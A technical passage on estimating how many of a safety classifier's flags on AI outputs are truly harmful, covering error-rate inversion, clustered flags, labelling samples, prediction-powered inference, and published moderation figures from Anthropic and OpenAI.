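Shared calibration reversed the sign of the comparison, and its intervals excluded the true value by a wide margin. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Putting Mistral Large's error rates into the formula gives an error of about −46 points in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. This accounts for most of the actual error of −52 points, since the estimate was 24.4% and the true accuracy was 76.6%. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference.

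Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference, with an interval, as a warning sign. This works in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.46. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero under both graders, but shared calibration still failed. Gemma 3's true accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than Qwen's, but the estimated differences were −8.9 and −5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in J consistent with zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

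An operator who wants to know the harmful fraction should compare a safety classifier's false-positive rates rather than J. If the sensitivity in Example B rose to 91% while β rose to 2%, J would stay at 0.89 and the estimated harmful fraction would still be about 53%. A milder version of this occurred with the MMLU-Pro engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, but its sensitivity was about 5 points higher, which partly offset the drop in J. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration gave a difference in accuracy of 20.8 points when the true difference was 1.2.

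The graders in this study were also much weaker than the classifier in Example B, with J between 0.09 and 0.67. Dividing by such a small J accounts for much of the error in the study's estimates. In Example B, J is 0.89, so dividing by it adds little error, and the estimate fails because harmful outputs are so rare.

Either check requires labelled outputs from the new model, so shared calibration saves less labelling work. Once the rates have proved stable across several models, the operator has better reason to reuse them.

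### Flags that come in clusters

Even when the error rates are right, the standard errors given so far assume that flags are independent. When flags come in clusters, from one user or from a campaign across many accounts, the flagged count varies more than a binomial or Poisson count would, which in Babenov and Satunin's simulations increased false alarms in every test. (The mixtures of Poisson distributions described earlier make the amount of traffic vary. Clustering adds variation even when N is fixed.)

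Suppose the outputs come in clusters of size c, and let ρ be the correlation between flags in the same cluster. It is zero if the flags are independent and 1 if the classifier always flags all of a cluster or none of it. Each output contributes q(1 − q) to the variance of the flagged count, and each of the other c − 1 outputs in its cluster adds ρq(1 − q). The total variance is therefore Nq(1 − q) multiplied by the *design effect*,

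D = 1 + (c − 1)ρ,

and the standard error grows by √D. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, D is 5.5 and the standard error is about 2.3 times as large. In Example B, the standard deviation of the flagged count rises from 33 to 77, and the standard error of φ rises from 2.8 points to 6.6. The 95% interval would run from below zero to about 21%.

Clusters usually differ in size, and the largest ones increase the standard error most. A common approximation replaces c with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Nine clusters of one output and one cluster of 91 have an average size of ten, but this formula gives 83. With the same correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 6.5 times as large.

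One user can badly distort the estimate. Suppose someone in Example B sends 500 near-copies of a harmless request and the classifier flags every output. The flagged set grows to 1,589, and inversion estimates that 37% of it is harmful, when the true fraction is 5.7%.

Calibration sets can be clustered too. If 10,000 known-harmless outputs came from 1,000 users, ten from each, and the correlation were again 0.5, they would measure β only as precisely as about 1,800 independent outputs.

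An operator can allow for clustering with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new data sets from the existing one and measures how much the estimate varies. It has to draw whole users or campaigns, because drawing single outputs would break up the clusters. Fiedler likewise keeps both models' answers to a question together, but does not cover dependence between questions.

If the aim is to estimate the realised fraction, reviewers can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of the flagged outputs. The flagged set contains a fixed number of harmful outputs. If reviewers choose 200 of the 1,089 flags at random, every set of 200 is equally likely, whatever caused the flags. The harmful share of the sample therefore equals the realised fraction on average, and the standard error is still about 1.8 points, even if all 90 harmful outputs came from one person.

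To estimate the long-run fraction, the operator needs data from many weeks. If one person produced all 90, next week's flagged set might contain none, and labelling every flag from this week would not reveal how often such people appear.

The reviewers also have to choose individual flags at random. Suppose they instead chose 20 users and read ten flags from each. If the labels within a user had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 labels would give about as much information as 36 independent labels. Reading the first 200 flags of the day could be worse, since many of them might come from the same campaign.

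### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

To estimate φ for a company's classifier, an outsider would need the number of outputs screened, the number flagged and the classifier's error rates on that traffic. Alternatively, the size of a random sample of flags and the number that reviewers confirmed would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have published parts of both sets of figures.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The table compares the first half of 2026 with Anthropic's figures for the previous six months. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

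| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Mistaken bans may have become more common, but Anthropic may also have changed how it reviews appeals. As on other platforms, appeals give only a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, here about 0.4% of bans in 2026. The figures also count accounts rather than outputs, and include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region.

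Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers", which block dangerous requests and outputs, brought a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries. For the next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The second figure is a flagged share, because production traffic can include harmful requests. It implies that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but we can learn almost nothing about φ from it. If the classifier caught 90% of harmful requests, 90% of its flags would be correct when those requests made up 0.05% of traffic, but fewer than 2% would be correct when they made up 0.001%.

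For newer models, Anthropic has mostly published comparisons. It says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

The August biology update allows a rough bound. If the retrained classifier still caught everything that Anthropic meant to block, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests were false positives. But Anthropic verified only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on such content. It had also rewritten the rules for what to block, so the bound measures the old classifier against the new rules. The mix of requests in the tests may also differ from live traffic.

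*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages indicate distress in users, not harmful outputs. OpenAI acknowledges that a useful detector has to tolerate some false positives, but it doesn't give its own detector's precision or sensitivity. If the detector had Example B's error rates, fewer than 1% of its flags for psychosis or mania would be correct. If the 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.005% would account for half of it.

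OpenAI also tested the model on conversations chosen to be difficult, and cautions that the error rates on those tests do not represent average production traffic. An outsider therefore could not use those rates to estimate how many live responses are harmful.

The moderation reports required by EU law may eventually provide better figures. Online services must publish them at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, so its data do not describe all of Claude's traffic.

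The most complete published example of flags and their review involves chats with contractors rather than the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human turn from the period when the filters were off for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful responses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

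The realised fraction of clear misuse among those 62 transcripts is zero, with no sampling error. With a uniform prior, the long-run fraction could still be as high as 4.6%. The harmful fraction of all 1,197 depends on what counts as harmful. Red-teamers deliberately ask for dangerous material, so many of their transcripts may contain the content the search was meant to find, even though nobody intended to misuse it. Estimating φ for harmful content would require counting the flagged transcripts that contained it, including those from Anthropic's own teams.

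## Combining partial labels with the classifier's error rates

An operator often has both a few hundred labelled flags and a classifier with measured error rates, and so can combine labelling with error-rate inversion instead of choosing between them. How much the error rates improve the estimate from the labels depends mostly on how precisely the operator knows the false-positive rate.

### What labels on flagged outputs reveal

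Suppose reviewers have read all 1,089 flagged outputs in Example B and found 90 harmful. The other 999 are false positives, so the operator knows the realised φ exactly. The operator also knows β almost exactly. It is 999 divided by the number of harmless outputs in the traffic, which depends only slightly on how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. β is 1.000% if the classifier missed none and 1.009% if it missed 900.

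The sensitivity could be almost anything. It would be 100% in the first case, where the prevalence is 0.09%, and 9% in the second, where the prevalence is 0.99%. Reading more flagged outputs cannot determine the sensitivity, because every harmful output the classifier missed is in the unflagged set.

Even 200 labels give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 0.037 percentage points. An operator would need about 72,000 known-harmless outputs to match that precision.

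To estimate sensitivity, reviewers have to read unflagged outputs too. In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) propose reading every flagged record and a random sample of the rest. They apply this to a program that searches the medical records of 3,336 patients for recurrent breast cancer, with samples of 125 to 175 unflagged records. If reviewers read one unflagged record in ten, for example, each missed case they find counts as ten.

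This design works poorly when harm is as rare as in Example B. The classifier missed 10 of the 98,911 unflagged outputs, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none of them. The estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, although the data would be consistent with a value as low as 23%. If the sample contained one, that output would count as 99, and the estimate would fall to 48%. To show that the sensitivity is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 unflagged outputs without finding any harm. With 10 missed outputs in the traffic, they would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding none.

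Tang and colleagues also use the program's risk scores to choose more records from groups where misses are likely. In their simulations, this reduced the error when misses were concentrated in certain groups, but helped little when the scores predicted misses poorly.

Alternatively, the operator can collect known-harmful outputs from elsewhere. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known violations are enough to measure a scanner's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, even if the scanner catches only half of them. These examples must not come from the scanner's own flags, or the measured sensitivity will always be 100%.

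A classifier can therefore miss many harmful outputs even when all its flags are confirmed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a model's answers were misaligned. In an audit of 80 answers, an independent rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but found 20 more misaligned answers among the other 66, so the judge had caught only 41% of them. That figure probably understates its usual sensitivity, because the audit deliberately included borderline cases. In a blinded sample of 320 answers, its sensitivity was 85%.

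### A gate that flagged nothing

The gap between precision and sensitivity was wider in *Catching One in Five*, by Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei. They studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passes or fails each test conversation. People who read one batch of transcripts found nine recurring kinds of defect, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%).

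Labels on flagged outputs could not have helped in the batch of 100 conversations described earlier, because the gate flagged nothing and so missed all 23 confirmed defects.

The cause was mostly that the gate didn't use the quality scores a language model gave each conversation. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. Checking those 121 flags would have shown a precision of 100% but revealed nothing about wrong orders or ignored confirmations.

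Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that a failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true defect rate. This is correct only because the gate's sensitivity is unknown. If a gate were known to catch 20% of defective conversations and it failed none of 100, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 15% were defective. But this gate may have been unable to detect most of the defects, in which case a failure rate of zero doesn't limit how common they were.

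The language model's notes would be a better starting point. Reviewers could label a random sample of the 125 conversations with notes and another of the 95 without, then weight each group's results by its size. The estimate would still apply only to these test conversations, which included unusually many of the long, complicated orders that the gate handles worst.

### One model for both sources

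The method for combining labels with an estimate of the background starts from the earlier model of two Poisson counts. It uses a Gamma(a₁, r₁) prior for h, the average number of harmful flags, and a Gamma(a₂, r₂) prior for g, the average number of harmless ones. The classifier raises F flags, and reviewers label m of them, chosen at random, and find that k are harmful.

As before, U is the number of unlabelled flags, F − m, and u is the number of those that are harmful. Multiplying the earlier weights by the probability of drawing k harmful flags in the sample, and simplifying, makes the probability of each u proportional to

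[U!/(u! (U − u)!)] × Γ(a₁ + k + u) × Γ(a₂ + m − k + U − u) × [(1 + r₂)/(1 + r₁)]^u.

This is the earlier formula with U in place of F, a₁ + k in place of a₁, and a₂ + m − k in place of a₂. Each harmful label adds one to the signal's shape parameter, and each harmless label adds one to the background's. If the two rates are equal, the last factor is 1, and the formula becomes the beta-binomial distribution from labelling alone. The total count then adds no information, as in the case without labels.

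Conjugacy therefore still holds, in the sense that the posterior for h is a finite mixture of gamma distributions. A computer can add up the mixture's U + 1 terms without random sampling.

This method fails when the analyst also wants the prevalence and has to estimate the sensitivity. Casadei describes a fuller physics model with Beta priors on the efficiencies for signal and background, then sets it aside as too complicated for the purpose. The efficiencies multiply the unknown averages, so the updated distributions no longer belong to a standard family. The same problem arises when the number of flags varies more than a Poisson count would. When the error rates are uncertain, the analyst can still use the earlier algorithm, which draws ε, β and q at random, and weight each resulting value of φ by φ^k × (1 − φ)^(m − k), so that values that fit the labels better count for more.

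In Example B, inversion with exact error rates gives the realised fraction with a standard error of 2.9 points, and 200 labels give it with 1.8. The two errors are independent, because one comes from chance variation in the number of false positives and the other from the choice of flags to read. The most precise combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. Its standard error is

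1/√(1/2.9² + 1/1.8²),

or about 1.5 points. If the background average is exactly 999 and 17 of the 200 labelled flags are harmful, the joint model gives about 94 harmful outputs, with a 95% interval of 64 to 128. The labels alone gave 62 to 138.

The improvement depends on how well the operator knows β. The table gives the standard error of the realised fraction.

| Known-harmless outputs used to measure β | Inversion alone | Inversion and 200 labels |
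|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 points | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 9.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| β known exactly | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

With 1,000 known-harmless outputs, adding inversion reduces the error of the label-based estimate by less than 1%. Even knowing the error rates exactly would help only as much as labeling about 60 more flagged outputs here. It makes sense for an operator to use a very large calibration set they already have, but not to build one just to avoid that extra labeling.

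### When the two estimates disagree

The operator can also compare the two independent estimates to check the error rates. In Example B, with β known exactly, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(2.9² + 1.8²), or 3.4 points. A difference of more than about 6.7 points would occur by chance only one time in 20.

A few labels would be enough to detect the earlier doubling of β to 2%, but smaller shifts are harder to detect. If β rose to 1.09%, inversion would give about 15% and the labels about 8%. The test would detect that difference about two times in three. β would have to rise by about 0.11 percentage points for the test to detect the change four times in five. If β were measured on only 1,000 outputs, even a gap of 50 percentage points between the two estimates could be due to chance.

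The operator should make this comparison before fitting the joint model. Suppose the calibration set has a million outputs and β has doubled since. Given 9 harmful labels out of 200, the joint model would return a harmful fraction of about 43%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, when the true value is 4.3%. So few harmful labels would be very unlikely if the fraction were 43%, but because the model treats the background rate as almost certain, it assigns an even lower probability to the number of false positives that a 4.3% fraction implies. When the two sources are inconsistent, the operator should either use the labels alone or widen the background prior to allow for a shift.

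A disagreement between the two estimates doesn't prove that β has changed. Reviewers may have made mistakes, or the labelled flags may not be a random sample. Agreement doesn't rule out a fall in sensitivity, because neither estimate would reveal one.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, calculate how much imposing wrong error rates on a joint model biases its estimate of prevalence. They assume that humans have labelled a random sample of a model's answers and that a larger set has only an automated judge's verdicts. In Example B, a small mistake in β would bias the estimate 999 times as much as an equal mistake in ε. The bias remains as the data accumulate, while the random error shrinks, so slightly wrong rates can improve an estimate from a small sample but worsen one from a large sample.

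Shen and colleagues' own method is a compromise that confines each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled answers. When they used it to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, the average squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, which means the typical error was less than 5% lower. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence cut the squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The method uses the same labels for the intervals and the estimate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover.

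### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the sources is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which doesn't require the classifier's error rates. It needs human labels on a random sample of outputs and the classifier's verdicts on all of them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a tuning parameter, λ, to the original method. Write ȳ for the harmful share of the labelled sample, and f̄ for the average verdict, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. The estimate is

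ȳ + λ(f̄ among unlabelled outputs − f̄ among labelled outputs).

If the labelled sample happens to have a higher share of flagged outputs than the rest of the traffic, its share of harmful outputs is probably too high as well, and the second term corrects for that. Setting λ to 1 gives the original PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance.

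The choice matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of Example B's 100,000 outputs are harmful, and reviewers label a random 1,000 outputs to estimate that number. The table gives standard errors from large-sample formulas. They are only a rough guide here, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful output.

| Method | Standard error (harmful outputs) |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100 |
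| PPI++ | 96 |
| PPI | 318 |
| Error-rate inversion | 357 |

Plain PPI does badly because it treats every flag as one harmful output, although only one flag in twelve is correct. The best λ is about 0.08, which is close to φ, so PPI++ counts each flag as about a twelfth of a harmful output. Even then, adding the classifier's verdicts barely improves the estimate over using the labels alone.

Within the flagged set, combining the labels with the classifier's flags doesn't improve on using the labels alone. Every output there is flagged, so f̄ is 1 among both the labelled and the unlabelled outputs. The correction is therefore zero for any λ, and the estimate is the harmful share of the labelled sample.

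To gain anything, the operator needs a measurement that varies among flagged outputs, such as the classifier's score or a second judge's verdict. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the size of the gain. If s is the labelled share and ρ is the correlation between the measurement and the true label, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the labels-only estimate by

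1 − (1 − s)ρ².

That applies to the long-run fraction. For the realised fraction, the factor is 1 − ρ².

In the earlier example of reviewing by score, the 200 highest-scoring flags contained 54 of the 90 harmful outputs. Membership in that group has a correlation of 0.32 with harmfulness, so adjusting the estimate after labelling using only group membership reduces the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.7. Using the same two groups to choose which flags to label reduced it to 1.5, so this score is more useful for choosing flags than for adjusting the estimate afterwards.

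A good second judge would help more. If it had 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate on the flagged outputs, its verdicts would have a correlation of 0.72 with the labels, and the standard error would be about 1.2 points. With labels alone, the operator would need about 350 to match that. The operator could use the 200 labels to estimate how much weight to give the second judge's verdicts, without knowing its error rates in advance.

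### Why these methods beat inversion, and when they don't

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Yiqun Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the variance of PPI is never higher than that of error-rate inversion. The two variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. Inversion uses the labelled sample to measure the judge's error rates but makes no use of how many of those items were truly positive. It also divides by J, which magnifies the error when the judge is weak.

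Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ when labels and verdicts are yes-or-no and there is no outside information about the error rates. *Maximum likelihood*, which chooses the prevalence and error rates that make all the data most probable, does equally well. So a joint model has no large-sample advantage over PPI++ unless it includes extra information, such as a large set of known-harmless outputs.

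In their simulations, each data set had 2,000 items, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had human labels. The prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the inversion intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. With only 1% of items labelled, inversion was also noticeably biased.

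They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The estimates combined the verdicts of two language models acting as judges with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The inversion intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they excluded few possible rates.

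Neither test resembles Example B, where the prevalence is 0.1% and the classifier is much better. The proof covers such cases, but it compares methods that use the same random sample of labels. It doesn't apply when an operator has measured β on a million known-harmless outputs, which inversion can use but PPI cannot.

Random labelling is essential for PPI and PPI++. Suppose the operator of Example B instead labels a calibration set in which half the outputs are harmful. Plain PPI would estimate a prevalence of 5.6%, and PPI++ with a λ of 0.08 would estimate about 46%. Inversion would correctly give 0.1%, because it doesn't use the calibration set's prevalence. Labelling only flagged outputs causes a similar problem if an analyst uses those labels to estimate prevalence in the whole traffic. The labels are suitable for estimating φ if reviewers choose the outputs at random from the flagged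 set.

The labels also have to cover the period being estimated. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses PPI to correct a language model's classification of posts, with a separate correction for each political camp. This assumes that the model's errors stayed the same throughout the period, as the paper acknowledges. An operator could avoid that assumption by labelling a few flags every week.

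### Correcting counts of AI incidents

A joint model can also correct counts from a classifier with many categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson compare experts' ranking of security risks with the number of incidents each risk has caused. Three language models sorted 6,639 incident reports into 20 risk categories or marked them as outside the list. Lambros and Wilson then corrected each category's count for the classifier's precision and sensitivity.

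The basic correction adjusts the classifier's count for its precision and recall. If the classifier puts 100 reports in a category with a precision of 30%, about 30 of them belong there. If it also finds only half of the reports that belong, the true number is about 60. Incident counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so Lambros and Wilson use a *negative binomial distribution*, which has an extra parameter for the spread. The posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with 16,000 draws from *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that spends more time at more probable values.

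Each category's precision has a Beta posterior based on the reports that people checked. The estimate is useful for categories where they checked many reports. But in one category they checked only one, and the posterior had a mean of 33% and a 90% interval of 3% to 78%.

Sensitivity is the weaker part of the model. Most of the reports describe software vulnerabilities, but 342 come from a database of harms caused by AI. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had measured the classifier's sensitivity on those 342 reports, so the model uses a Beta(1, 101) prior with a mean of about 1%. Dividing a count by a sensitivity in the middle 90% of that prior increases it by a factor of between 34 and nearly 2,000. This is one reason many categories could plausibly rank in any of ten or more places.

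Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. Low precision can only reduce a count, so any upward correction must come from low sensitivity. A high corrected count may therefore reflect an assumption about missed incidents more than evidence of them.

The labels used as ground truth may also be unreliable. One reviewer labelled all 1,200 reports, first without seeing the models' votes and then again after seeing them. The first labels differed from the models' consensus in about 75% of cases (roughly 900), but the final labels differed in only 553, so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases. The models may often have been right, but any mistake the reviewer copied from them would count as a correct classification and raise the measured precision.
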